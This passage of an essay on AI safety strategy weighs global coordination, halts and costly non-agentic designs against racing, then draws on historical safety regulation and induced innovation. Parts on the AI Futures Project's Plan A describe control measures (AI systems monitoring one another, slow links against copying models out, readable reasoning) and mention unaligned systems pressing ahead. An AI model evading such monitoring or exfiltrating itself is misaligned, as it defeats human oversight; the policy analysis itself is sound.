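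### Whether solving the technical problem only buys time

*Handling destructive technology* (Christiano, 2016) considers a broader dilemma, which challenges the case for all research on making AI safe. AI is unlikely to be the last invention that lets a few people do enormous damage. If the world finds a way to restrain everyone before advanced AI arrives, nobody will build unsafe AI, so it won't matter whether researchers know how to make it safe. If the world never finds a way, some later invention will destroy it even if AI is made safe. On this view, solving the technical problem only delays the need for global coordination.

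Christiano accepted that it was a delay but thought the work was very valuable anyway, partly because advanced AI could itself make coordination easier.

He considered coordination sufficient only if it would keep the world safe even if building a superhuman AI destroyed everything at once. He imagined, for example, an agency that controlled every chip factory and every powerful computer. To stop anyone from building a rival industry, the agency would mostly have to watch for groups of several hundred people working together, as police already do with organised crime. He thought this would be much safer than letting everyone have powerful computers and monitoring how they used them.

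Some readers were appalled and compared the agency to a dictatorship. Christiano replied that he was only saying it was possible. But if he was right about enforcement, a government that could police how companies use AI might find it easier to take away the hardware. There would then be fewer situations where it could impose a costly design but not a halt.

In a discussion with the computer engineer Wei Dai, Christiano turned his argument into what he called a very crude model. P1 is the probability that the world coordinates before it develops AI that would be catastrophic without a technical solution. P2 is the probability that it coordinates before the next hurdle after that, such as another destructive technology. The value of a technical solution is then:

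if there is no later hurdle: 1 − P1

if there is a later hurdle: P2 − P1

A solution makes no difference if the world has already coordinated, so its value can't exceed 1 − P1, where P1 is the probability of that coordination. If P1 is 20 percent, the solution saves the world in the other 80 percent of cases. Now suppose the world must also clear a later hurdle, and the probability that it does, P2, is 60 percent. The solution then saves the world in only 40 percent of cases, because in another 40 percent the world survives AI but fails at the later hurdle.

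Christiano thought that a world that had failed to coordinate before AI would have at least an even chance of doing so before the next hurdle:

(P2 − P1) / (1 − P1) ≥ 1/2

If so, the need for later coordination can reduce the value of a technical solution by half at most.

Dai thought one half was far too high. He read Christiano as arguing only that AI could help people coordinate about as much as it helps them invent destructive technologies, which doesn't establish even odds. If P1 is 20 percent and P2 is 30 percent, the solution is worth 10 percentage points, an eighth of what it would be worth without the later hurdle.

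Dai also thought that some later hurdles would be philosophical, such as working out how AI systems can safely merge or improve themselves. Nearly every AI system, aligned or not, would want to prevent a technology that destroys everything. But if aligned systems had to wait for slow humans to settle a philosophical question, unaligned systems might prefer to press ahead. Christiano answered that unaligned systems might find it just as hard to work out what they wanted. If Dai is right, though, aligned systems would still face a safety tax after researchers had solved alignment.

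*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* suggests that coordination could follow technical success if the first people to control a superhuman AI saw how dangerous the situation was, declared a global moratorium, enforced it with their AI, and shared the benefits to win over other governments. This would raise P2, but it depends on those people having good judgment.

In his model, Christiano assumes that people will use a solution once researchers have found it. This assumption is reasonable if the solution costs almost nothing. A costly design needs some coordination before anyone will adopt it, so we also need to ask how much cost the world can bear.

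### A worked example

In this invented example, there is a 60 percent chance that coordination can absorb a 5 percent cost, a 25 percent chance that it can absorb a 50 percent cost, and a 10 percent chance that it can fully halt dangerous development. A world that can halt development can also absorb either of the smaller costs, so the 60 percent and the 25 percent both include this 10 percent.

| | Cheap design (5% cost) | Costly design (50% cost) |
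|---|---|---|
| Coordination can carry the cost | 60% | 25% |
| Coordination can also achieve a halt | 10% | 10% |
| Cases in which the design could help | 50% | 15% |
| Chance that the design works | 20% | 70% |
| Chance that it prevents a catastrophe | 10% | 10.5% |

The less costly design could help in more than three times as many cases, but the costly one is three and a half times as likely to work, so their values are almost equal. Rejecting the costly design because of its cost alone would be a mistake, since reliability matters just as much here.

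If both designs were available, people could use the costly one in the 15 percent of cases where they could afford it and the cheap one in another 35 percent. Together they would prevent a catastrophe 17.5 percent of the time. Each design therefore adds at least 7 percentage points even if the other exists, which is a good reason to fund both.

The result depends heavily on the chance of a halt. If that chance is 20 percent and the other probabilities stay the same, the cheap design is worth 8 percent and the costly one 3.5 percent. If a halt is impossible, the cheap design is worth 12 percent and the costly one 17.5 percent. Someone therefore has little reason to work on costly designs if they think a world willing to give up half of AI's performance would nearly always stop AI completely, and much more reason if they think governments will restrict AI but never stop it.

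The calculation assumes that the costly design has no value if a halt is possible or if a developer would have to adopt it alone. Both assumptions understate the design's value.

### Dai's success stories

Dai, in *AI Safety Success Stories* (2019), compared five ways in which researchers hoped their work might lead to a good future:

- **Sovereign singleton:** a superhuman AI takes over the world and runs it according to human values.
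- **Pivotal tool:** people use an oracle, or an AI that carries out single tasks, for one decisive act, and it then waits for instructions.
- **Corrigible contender:** an AI follows its users' current wishes while competing with other AI systems, including any unaligned ones.
- **Interim quality-of-life improver:** world powers limit AI to give safety researchers more time, and meanwhile people use safe but less capable systems to cure diseases and solve other problems.
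- **Research assistant:** a project with a lead builds AI to help with its research, and so extends the lead.

| Success story | Autonomy | Tolerates lost performance | Assumes strong global coordination | Capability lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign singleton | High | Yes | No | High |
| Pivotal tool | Low | Yes | No | High |
| Corrigible contender | Medium | No | No | None |
| Interim quality-of-life improver | Low | Yes | Yes | None |
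| Research assistant | Low | Some | No | Low |

The corrigible contender is the only story in Dai's table that needs neither a lead nor global coordination, and the only one that allows no loss of performance. The table therefore supports Christiano's demand for competitive methods in a close race without coordination. The three low-autonomy stories, where non-agentic AI fits most naturally, all depend on a lead or on coordination.

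The interim quality-of-life improver is a direct answer to the dilemma. It is meant for a world where world powers have coordinated well enough to hold back dangerous AI, but people still want a safe system that is less capable than the best one developers could build. Dai credited the idea to Shah, who was less sure how much coordination it required. It might need little if the limited system is competitive, but it would need a great deal if powerful unaligned AI is very easy to build.

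### What a halt gives up

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that would still let people use today's AI where it is safe. It concedes that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues add in the version published in July 2026 that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

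Under that agreement, people would get no better AI until researchers learned to build superintelligence safely. A proven non-agentic design would let governments allow some progress in the meantime. Even a system half as useful as the best agent would be a large gain for patients who would otherwise wait for new medicines without it.

Better medicines would also make a long delay easier to justify, since Carlsmith points out that the argument for waiting is stronger if less powerful AI can reduce other dangers in the meantime. On his figures, a year of delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points, the same as the yearly death rate. If less powerful AI cut the death rate by a third, a reduction of 0.5 points would be enough.

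Limited systems could also make waiting more dangerous. Carlsmith worries that AI may put biological weapons within reach of more people before good defences exist. A non-agentic system could contribute to this just by answering questions about viruses, so governments would still have to decide which answers it may give.

### Whether a safe substitute makes agreement easier

Carlsmith suspects that governments are less likely to adopt a plan for restraint if it doesn't allow harmless uses of AI or set out how developers can get approval for safer systems. A known safer design could therefore help governments coordinate on adopting it, much as substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals helped them agree on the ozone treaty.

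Suppose coordination has a 25 percent chance of absorbing a 50 percent cost, and a working non-agentic system would raise that chance to 30 percent. In the worked example, the value of the costly design would then rise from 10.5 to 14 percent. Researchers would need to develop the design before the negotiations, because a system that people can try is more persuasive than a promise. This is a reason to work on costly designs even while nobody is willing to accept their cost.

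The worked example also assumes that imposing a design is always easier than imposing a halt. This is probably true politically, since companies and their customers lose less. But a design may not be easier to enforce, because inspectors can't tell which systems are agents by counting chips. If inspectors couldn't enforce the design in a third of the cases where it could help, its value would drop from 10.5 to 7 percent.

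One reader of a recent plan for slowing AI gave a hypothetical example of how hard partial restrictions might be to administer. An Indian company publishes a method for making its AI more pleasant to use, and a lenient regulator approves it. Academics then notice that the model seems cleverer, although its test scores haven't changed. American officials have to decide whether the company broke the rules while also handling complaints about a European model's bias and a Brazilian model's persuasiveness. A complete halt would avoid these disputes because there would be no new models.

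Carlsmith admits that anything short of a complete halt may be too complicated at first, but he doesn't want governments to plan only for a halt. He wants them to set safety standards for each new stage of AI and adjust the standards if unapproved projects start to catch up. The largest safety tax governments could impose would then change over time. They might require a design with a very high safety tax while unapproved projects were far behind, and accept one with a lower tax as the gap closed.

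### Spending a lead

A developer that is far enough ahead can use a costly design without anyone else's agreement. It slows down to work on safety, but not for so long that its rivals overtake it. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". Burning a lead doesn't require a treaty or an inspector, and it puts less power in the hands of a central authority than an international agreement would.

The drawback is that a lead may be short. OpenAI's lead in September 2026 was too short for it to use a design that needs three times as much training compute and still stay ahead. If every cautious developer races to build a lead that it can use later, the leads may stay short. A developer that uses its lead on a costly design also has less time to deal with any other danger it discovers.

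A leader that uses up its lead has also done nothing to stop the developers behind it. In Dai's stories, it has to use the safe system to change the situation. A research assistant might make later systems easier to align, while a pivotal tool might help shut down rival projects. Dai warned that shutting down rivals could destabilise world politics and that many governments would want to obtain the system that had done it. The American race to superintelligence that MIRI rejects would have a similar aim on a national scale, since the winner would control AI development everywhere by force instead of by agreement.

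A developer could also slow down even though it would fall behind. Carlsmith notes that it could then put more of its resources into safety research and share the results. If the research made a costly design cheaper, developers still in the race might adopt it. Until they did, they would be as dangerous as before.

### A plan between racing and stopping

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out a detailed plan for restraining AI without stopping it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its authors, had sorted AI plans in 2025 by how much political will they would need. *AI 2040* also contains several plans. Countries race to superintelligence in Plan D and shut down development for a long time in Plan S. *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through a deal between the United States and China. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the deal would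 involve a "verified slowdown", with companies in several countries continuing to develop AI slowly and safely.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the writing, describes the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would move nearly all advanced chips into data centres that both could inspect. They would set a common ceiling on what AI could do and raise it together. Existing companies would keep training and selling AI below the ceiling. In the mid-2030s the governments would hold the ceiling at about the level of the most brilliant people and use AI at that level to work on alignment.

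Most of these systems would be agents, so Plan A isn't a plan for non-agentic AI. But companies would use safety methods that might be uncompetitive in a race. Companies would keep the systems in data centres with such slow connections that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything the models did. Companies would also keep the models' reasoning readable, because they would no longer be under pressure to sacrifice readability for speed.

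If governments can do all this, they can presumably stop AI development. Alexander objects to a very long halt mainly because the agreement would probably collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years by his count. A country might also hide some of its chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would find 98.5 percent of them, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

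The worked example counts every halt as a permanent success. It has a halt in 10 percent of cases, so if half of the halts collapsed, the race would resume in 5 percent of cases. A design that halved AI's performance would probably go unused once coordination had broken down. It would help only if researchers had used the halt to greatly reduce that performance loss.

One reader asked why governments with this much political will wouldn't dismantle the chip industry. A member of the project's team replied that they might well be able to, and that this could be as good as Plan A or better. But he worried that in a world without advanced computers, a secret project with 100,000 chips could gain a large military advantage. Under Plan A, everyone else would already have powerful AI, so the same project would matter much less. A limited system might therefore be worth having even if governments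 could impose a halt, because it would help them defend against anyone who broke the agreement.

Plan A would also give up less growth than the word "slowdown" suggests. In a podcast episode by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that the economy could still grow very fast. Alexander expects double-digit or even triple-digit annual growth, but that estimate depends on the project's own forecast of what AI below the ceiling could do. If that forecast is much too high, countries would have a stronger reason to break the agreement.

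Another critic thinks the approach relies too heavily on controlling chips. Plan A would make AI research public, and he expects someone to discover and publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Others doubt this, and one estimates that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If the critic is right, an agreement based on chips would fail whether it allowed limited AI or none, and a costly design would have to become competitive before the agreement failed.

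## How regulated industries paid for expensive safety rules

Nobody knows how much cost governments could impose on AI companies, but they have imposed large safety costs on other industries, and economists have measured some of these. Companies and their customers absorbed the cost of testing medicines, certifying airliners, fitting safety equipment to cars and replacing the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But nuclear power's costs rose so much after the early 1970s that American utilities almost stopped building reactors.

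### Medicines

Congress changed how new drugs reach the American market in October 1962, as the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* recounts. Until then, a company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) blocked it within 60 days. A company now has to show in controlled trials that a drug works and get the agency's approval before selling it.

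Economists disagree about what this costs, mainly because they count different things. Moore, Zhang and Anderson (2018) counted only the pivotal trials, which supply the FDA's main evidence that a drug works. They put the median direct cost at $19 million per trial, and a drug may need several. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) started with all the money spent on a successful drug, then added a share of the spending on drugs that failed and the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) made similar adjustments for 38 drugs approved in 2019. *R&D Costs of New Medicines* (Simoens and Huys, 2021) reviewed earlier estimates.

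| Source | What the figure covers | Cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|
| Sertkaya and colleagues | Direct spending on a successful drug (mean) | $173 million |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | The same, plus failures | $516 million |
| Mulcahy and colleagues | Failures and capital included (median) | $708 million |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | Failures and capital included (mean) | $879 million |
| Mulcahy and colleagues | Failures and capital included (mean) | $1.31 billion |
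| Simoens and Huys | Highest estimate in their review | $2.83 billion |

A few very expensive drugs pull the averages up. Mulcahy and colleagues' mean falls to $950 million when two of the 38 drugs are left out. They also point out that the best-known estimate, $2.8 billion, relies on confidential drug-company figures that outsiders can't check.

Much of the cost comes from waiting. In the model used by Sertkaya and colleagues, approval comes almost ten years after the first laboratory and animal studies, and the cost of capital makes up 41 percent of the $879 million.

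Drug companies spend 18 to 25 percent of their revenue on research and development, depending on the survey. Simoens and Huys report that 50 to 58 percent of development costs go on clinical work, so human trials take very roughly 9 to 15 percent of revenue. Requiring these trials adds less than that to companies' costs, because they would run some of them anyway.

Patients, insurers and taxpayers supply drug companies' revenue, but companies don't simply add the cost of trials to the price. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, a company sets the price that will earn it the most from then on, regardless of what it has already spent on research. Patents and other exclusive rights keep cheap copies off the market for some years. The expected cost matters earlier, when the company decides whether to develop a drug at all, so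 some patients go without medicines that no company thought worth developing.

Foreign drug companies need the same approval to sell in the United States. The drug industry has grown a great deal under these rules. According to the Congressional Budget Office, it spent $83 billion on research in 2019, about ten times what it spent per year in the 1980s, adjusted for inflation.

The political opening came from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices and advertising since 1959. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, he alerted the press to thalidomide in July 1962 to revive a bill that he later said was losing momentum. The drug's American distributor had already given doctors more than 2.5 million tablets while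 waiting for approval. Both houses of Congress passed the revised bill unanimously.

### Airliners

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve an airliner's design, the factory's production system and each finished aircraft. The cost of certification is hard to isolate, because a careful manufacturer would run many of the same tests without a regulator. Suppose certification added $1 billion to the costs of a programme that sold 1,000 aircraft at $100 million each. It would add 1 percent to the price, which passengers would eventually pay in their fares.

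Airlines also pay a running cost similar to that of having humans approve an AI system's actions. Autopilots do most of the flying on a typical trip, yet American and European regulators still require two pilots on large passenger aircraft, so no airline can undercut its rivals by flying with one.

Foreign manufacturers face much the same rules. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise one another's airworthiness certificates if these meet shared minimum standards, and Airbus needs the FAA's acceptance before American airlines can fly its aircraft. Crashes gave politicians the opportunity to tighten the rules. Congress created the FAA in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. But the industry had wanted federal rules since the 1920s, because fear of flying kept people from buying tickets. Air travel has grown enormously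 since then.

Shared rules didn't remove the temptation to save money on safety. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching to the new model. The discount was less than 1 percent of the list price of about $120 million. Boeing later admitted that its employees had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved in both crashes. This supports Christiano's worry about competition, since even a very small cost mattered between two close rivals. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff, and many foreign regulators grounded the aircraft before it did.

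### Cars

American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys cars from dealers to test and can order recalls. Its contractors work out what the standards cost by taking cars apart and pricing each component. Simons (2024), in *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS*, puts the total at $2,428 for the average passenger car of model year 2019, or 9.2 percent of the car's cost.

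That figure includes equipment that companies would have fitted anyway. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) attributes 56 percent of the cost between 1968 and 2019 to legal requirements and the rest to voluntary improvements. It estimates total costs of just over $1 trillion, including fuel to move the extra weight, and benefits of $3.7 trillion in avoided economic losses, or $17.3 trillion if the value of longer and healthier lives is included.

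Car buyers pay for the required safety equipment, but it also protects them. Imported cars have to meet the same standards, so Japanese carmakers gained their large share of the American market without any advantage from laxer rules. Many of them later built factories in the United States.

Roughly 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads when Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965, and General Motors then caused a scandal by hiring detectives to investigate him. Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966, though no single accident had prompted it. Regulators mostly adapted the first standards from earlier government ones, according to GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. Later standards took much longer. NHTSA first proposed automatic crash protection in 1969, but airbags weren't compulsory in new cars until the late 1990s.

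### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later decided to phase them out completely. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010.

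CFCs made up a small part of the price of most products that contained them. In 1990, the United States began taxing the most common ones at $1.37 a pound, more than they had sold for a few years earlier. At the full rate, the tax on a refrigerator containing two pounds of CFCs would have been $2.74. Customers paid most of the cost through slightly higher prices, though drivers whose cars had older air conditioners could face a large repair bill. Rich countries have also paid more than $4 billion into a fund that helps developing countries comply.

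Under the Montreal Protocol, each government enforced the CFC limits on its own companies and reported national production and trade. The treaty also put pressure on non-members, because members had to stop trading CFCs with them. A country that stayed out would have lost most of its CFC export market and its foreign suppliers.

The discovery in 1985 of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica alarmed the public, even though nobody could trace a particular death to CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2 percent of its revenue from CFCs and expected to sell substitutes, which chemists had identified but factories weren't yet making in bulk. The companies that made CFCs stayed in business after the CFC market had almost disappeared.

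### Nuclear power

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, examined 107 American nuclear plants and found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Repeating a standard design didn't lower costs. For three of the four most common designs, the first plant built was the cheapest.

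How much of this was due to regulation is disputed. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 percent of the rise came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and administration. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites the same figure and says most observers blame increasing regulation for the rise in labour costs.

Eash-Gates and colleagues could separate the causes of rising costs only for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in. They attribute about 30 percent of the increase in its cost from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with construction, another 30 percent to redesign, and most of the rest to worsening performance at construction sites. If the cost had risen from $100 million to $200 million, the building would still have cost about $170 million without the interference.

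The containment building's direct costs were only 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant, so the 30 percent may not hold for the rest. The 30 percent also leaves out some of the cost of safety. One reason for the redesign was to let the reactor cool in an emergency without operators' help, which required a steel shell five times as thick. On the other hand, in a survey at six sites, craft workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours. More than a quarter of the lost time was due to missing materials and tools, which regulators had little to do with.

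Safety rules that changed during construction were particularly expensive for nuclear plants. In 1988, a government database of plant costs described how crews had to redo work as designs changed to meet new requirements. MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S.* also links many of the excess costs to last-minute design changes. A reactor takes years to build, so a new rule can arrive partway through construction. AI developers release new models far more often and could usually apply a new rule to the next one.

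Electricity customers, shareholders and lenders paid for the overruns. Two utilities in South Carolina abandoned a pair of reactors in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission enforced the rules and put permanent inspectors on building sites around the time of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident killed nobody directly, but a long pause in construction followed. Utilities had already been cancelling orders for several years, partly because electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected. Existing plants kept running and still produced about 20 percent of American electricity in 2019.

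Safety rules alone can't explain the decline, since other countries regulated reactors too. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research in which costs held steady in Japan from 1980 to 2011 and fell in France when the same company built the same model repeatedly. In the United States, regulatory problems and construction problems made each other worse. Utilities could charge their customers for part of the cost overruns, but they could also choose coal or gas for their next plant. Coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, so the extra caution about reactors probably increased deaths.

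### What the successful cases had in common

| | Medicines | Airliners | Cars | CFCs | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government controls access to the market | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Few producers | Fairly few | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few reactor makers, many utilities |
| Compliance is easy to check | With years of data | With long testing | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Visible deaths came first | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
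| Cheap alternative outside the rule | Rarely | Rarely | Older cars | Rarely | Coal and gas |

Control of the market appears in every column, so it may be necessary, but it isn't enough. Visible deaths helped in three cases, though a frightening measurement can have the same effect, as it did with the ozone treaty. Drug development is less concentrated than aircraft manufacturing, but the 20 largest companies in Mulcahy and colleagues' sample ran about 81 percent of clinical trial activity in 2019, and 20 companies are few enough for regulators to watch fairly closely.

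The last row seems the most important. A substitute helps when it is the safer product and the regulated companies can sell it, as DuPont did, but it hurts when the rule doesn't cover it and customers can switch to it. Competition from coal-fired power stations limited how much American reactor operators could spend on safety, much as a close foreign rival limits how strict a national AI licence can be.

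Five cases are too few to separate these conditions properly, and a list of famous safety laws leaves out the ones that industries defeated. The costs were also modest by the standards of the AI debate. They were about 9 percent for cars and perhaps 9 to 15 percent for medicines, while some safe AI designs might give up 40 or 50 percent of a system's performance. None of the four successes required customers to accept a product half as good. The drug rules do show that an industry can bear a delay of many years if all its members face it.

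### Where production moved

Companies sometimes escape a rule by moving the polluting work abroad, and some of the harm moves with it. After the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009, its exports of used batteries to Mexico rose sharply. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2022) found that Mexican battery recyclers increased production and that the health of newborns worsened within two miles of their plants.

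The general effect of regulation on moving production abroad looks smaller. *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2010) found that American multinationals affected by stricter clean-air rules increased their foreign assets by about 5 percent and their foreign output by about 9 percent. They didn't particularly favour developing countries. Moving a factory is expensive, and companies also care about skilled workers and nearby customers.

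Both rules applied to the place of production. A battery recycler that moved to Mexico no longer had to meet the American limit, whereas a drug company that moves its laboratory to Switzerland still needs the FDA's approval to sell to Americans. Rules on the products sold in a country therefore give companies much less reason to leave.

The ozone treaty limited production as well as trade, but its enforcement had a serious lapse. Atmospheric scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell again. Atmospheric measurements had revealed illegal production that inspectors hadn't found. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the air, though it does use chips and electricity.

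### Whether AI is comparable

Software crosses borders far more easily than cars or aircraft. Customs officers can hold a shipment of cars at a port, but anyone can copy a released model over the internet. Downloadable models are also only months behind the best closed ones, so customers who dislike a restricted service could run an unrestricted model themselves, much as utilities could turn to coal instead of nuclear power.

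Although an AI model can be copied as a file, a company that wants to serve millions of people with it also needs data centres, scarce advanced chips and customers who can legally pay it. A bank or hospital is unlikely to rely on an agent that its regulator has banned, even if the agent is better. Governments therefore have much the same leverage over commercial AI on this scale as they have over drug companies, and they have additional leverage because only a few companies make the chips.

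This reply is convincing for services on sale. It is weaker for small models that run on ordinary equipment, which better algorithms will keep making more capable. It also doesn't cover agents that a developer uses only in its own laboratory. Governments would have to regulate those agents where they are produced, and developers might well relocate to avoid the rules unless limits on chips also applied in the new location.

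Being first may also be worth far more in AI. Sertkaya and colleagues use an 11 percent cost of capital, so a year's delay adds about 11 percent to the cost of what a drug company has already invested. Meanwhile, the company's patents keep others from copying its drug, and rivals with different drugs have to go through their own trials. An AI developer has no such protection, and if it waited a year while others carried on, it could fall 15-fold behind in effective compute. Exemptions from a shared delay would therefore be much more damaging than in medicine.

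AI also differs from cars and aircraft in who gets hurt. Seat belts protect the person who buys the car, and airlines lose customers when their aircraft crash, but someone who buys a powerful AI agent may get all the convenience while strangers bear most of the risk. CFCs are the closer parallel here, though phasing them out cost buyers very little.

Finally, the harm might come before the rule. Legislators acted on medicines and aircraft after people had died, but a bad enough first AI disaster would leave nobody to learn from it. Thalidomide is slightly more encouraging than it first appears, because a smaller disaster had already led to a rule that limited the harm. The United States escaped the worst of it because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve the drug for lack of safety data. Her power to do so came from the weaker law of 1938, which Congress had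 passed after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people the year before. AI might follow the same course, but only if people survive its early accidents and are frightened enough by them to pass a law.

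## How safety costs fall once someone has to pay them

The cost of complying with a safety rule often falls once companies have to pay it, because they look for cheaper ways to comply and get better with practice. If that happens with AI, coordination might have to support a costly design for only a few years, until researchers and engineers make it competitive.

### Inventing around a high price

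In 1932 the economist John Hicks suggested that when something becomes more expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. Higher wages, for example, should lead to more labour-saving machines. Economists call this induced innovation. A safety rule can have the same effect as a price rise. If a city requires a driver in every taxi, taxi companies will pay more for software that keeps each driver busy.

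Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994, a period that includes the oil shocks, to estimate how energy prices affected the number of energy-saving inventions. He also used patent citations to measure how useful existing knowledge was to inventors, because high prices won't achieve much if inventors have little to build on. Higher prices and more useful knowledge both had strong positive effects on the number of inventions. A rule that makes unsafe AI expensive should therefore lead to more safety inventions if researchers have already done some of the basic work.

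Prices can also change what engineers work on without making them more inventive overall. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) cites a study of air conditioners by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, which found that innovation mostly made them cheaper to buy while energy prices were stable, but made them more energy-efficient after oil prices jumped.

Innovation may respond fairly modestly to higher costs. *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* (Dugoua and Gerarden, 2023) follows individual inventors as natural gas prices changed, and estimates that raising the gas price by the social cost of carbon (the damage its emissions do) would increase clean-energy patents by about a third. Very few inventors held patents in both clean and dirty energy, so a higher price didn't simply move people from one to the other. AI researchers may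 switch more easily, since safety and capability work need many of the same skills.

### Why research goes to whichever technology is ahead

Acemoglu and colleagues built a mathematical model of an economy that can use a clean or a dirty technology. Each scientist chooses which one to improve, and every improvement builds on earlier ones. Scientists earn more by improving a technology that is already good and has a large market. The scarcer product's higher price gives them a reason to improve the less advanced technology instead, but not a strong enough one if customers can easily switch between the two products.

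If both technologies are equally easy to improve, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is approximately:

(A_c / A_d)^((1 − α) × (ε − 1))

A_c and A_d are the productivities of the clean and dirty technologies, α is the share of machines in production, and ε measures how easily customers substitute one product for the other. If α is one third and ε is 3, the exponent is 4/3. When the clean technology is half as productive as the dirty one, clean research earns about 40 percent as much as dirty research, so without a policy every scientist works on the dirty technology. When the clean technology is a quarter as productive, clean research earns 16 percent as much.

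A government can reverse this by subsidising clean research. In the example, the subsidy has to raise the profits from clean research by about 150 percent if the clean technology is half as productive, and by about 535 percent if it is a quarter as productive. The subsidy can stop when the clean technology catches up. If research improves the clean technology by 10 percent a year, catching up takes about 7 years in the first case and 15 in the second, so delaying the subsidy makes it more expensive and means it has to last longer.

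How long the policy must last also depends on ε:

- **At or above 1/(1 − α), or 1.5 in the example:** a temporary subsidy is enough, provided that the environment is in good enough condition to survive the transition.
- **Between 1 and 1.5:** the government has to intervene permanently, because growth in the clean sector also increases demand for the dirty product.
- **Below 1:** the economy needs both products, and only an end to long-run growth prevents disaster.

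For AI, we can treat agents as the dirty technology and non-agentic systems as the clean one. An AI that suggests diagnoses may be a close substitute for one that makes them, because a doctor has to sign off anyway. In automated trading, an AI that only gives advice is a poor substitute for one that makes the trades. Non-agentic systems might therefore need only temporary help in medicine but permanent protection in finance. This is a theoretical result, though, and nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of AI.

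### Getting cheaper with practice

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Thomas Wright reported that the labour needed to build a Boeing aircraft fell by 20 percent each time the total number built doubled, according to Yeh and Rubin (2011), in *Uncertainties in Technology Experience Curves for Energy-Economic Models*. Economists now use his formula, the learning curve, for many products:

unit cost = first-unit cost × (cumulative output)^(−b)

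Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate is the percentage by which the cost falls:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Wright's b was 0.32. Since 2^(−0.32) is about 0.80, the learning rate was 20 percent.

Suppose a safety measure adds 50 percent to the cost of an AI system's answers, and its developer wants to reduce this to 10 percent. The cost of the measure has to fall to a fifth of its present level. With a learning rate of L, this takes ln(5) / −ln(1 − L) doublings of cumulative use. The last column of the table assumes one doubling every six months.

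| Learning rate | Doublings | Growth in cumulative use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12.6 | about 6,200-fold | 6.3 years |
| 16% | 9.2 | about 600-fold | 4.6 years |
| 20% | 7.2 | about 150-fold | 3.6 years |

Yeh and Rubin give 16 percent as the median in a survey of energy technologies.

If the developer has used the measure for a million answers so far, it needs about 6.2 billion in total at a learning rate of 12 percent, or about 150 million at 20 percent. A service that gives a billion answers a day could reach even the larger total within a week. But engineers probably learn very little from the billionth answer. If they learn mainly by fitting the measure to a new model, output should be counted in models, and a developer starting with its first would need about 150 models even at a learning rate of 20 percent.

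The formula also overstates the effect of practice, because other changes lower costs at the same time. Yeh and Rubin point out that cumulative output partly stands in for research, larger factories and ideas from other industries. They cite a British study of 12 ways of generating electricity, in which research generally reduced costs more than practice did.

### Scrubbers and the price of sulphur dioxide

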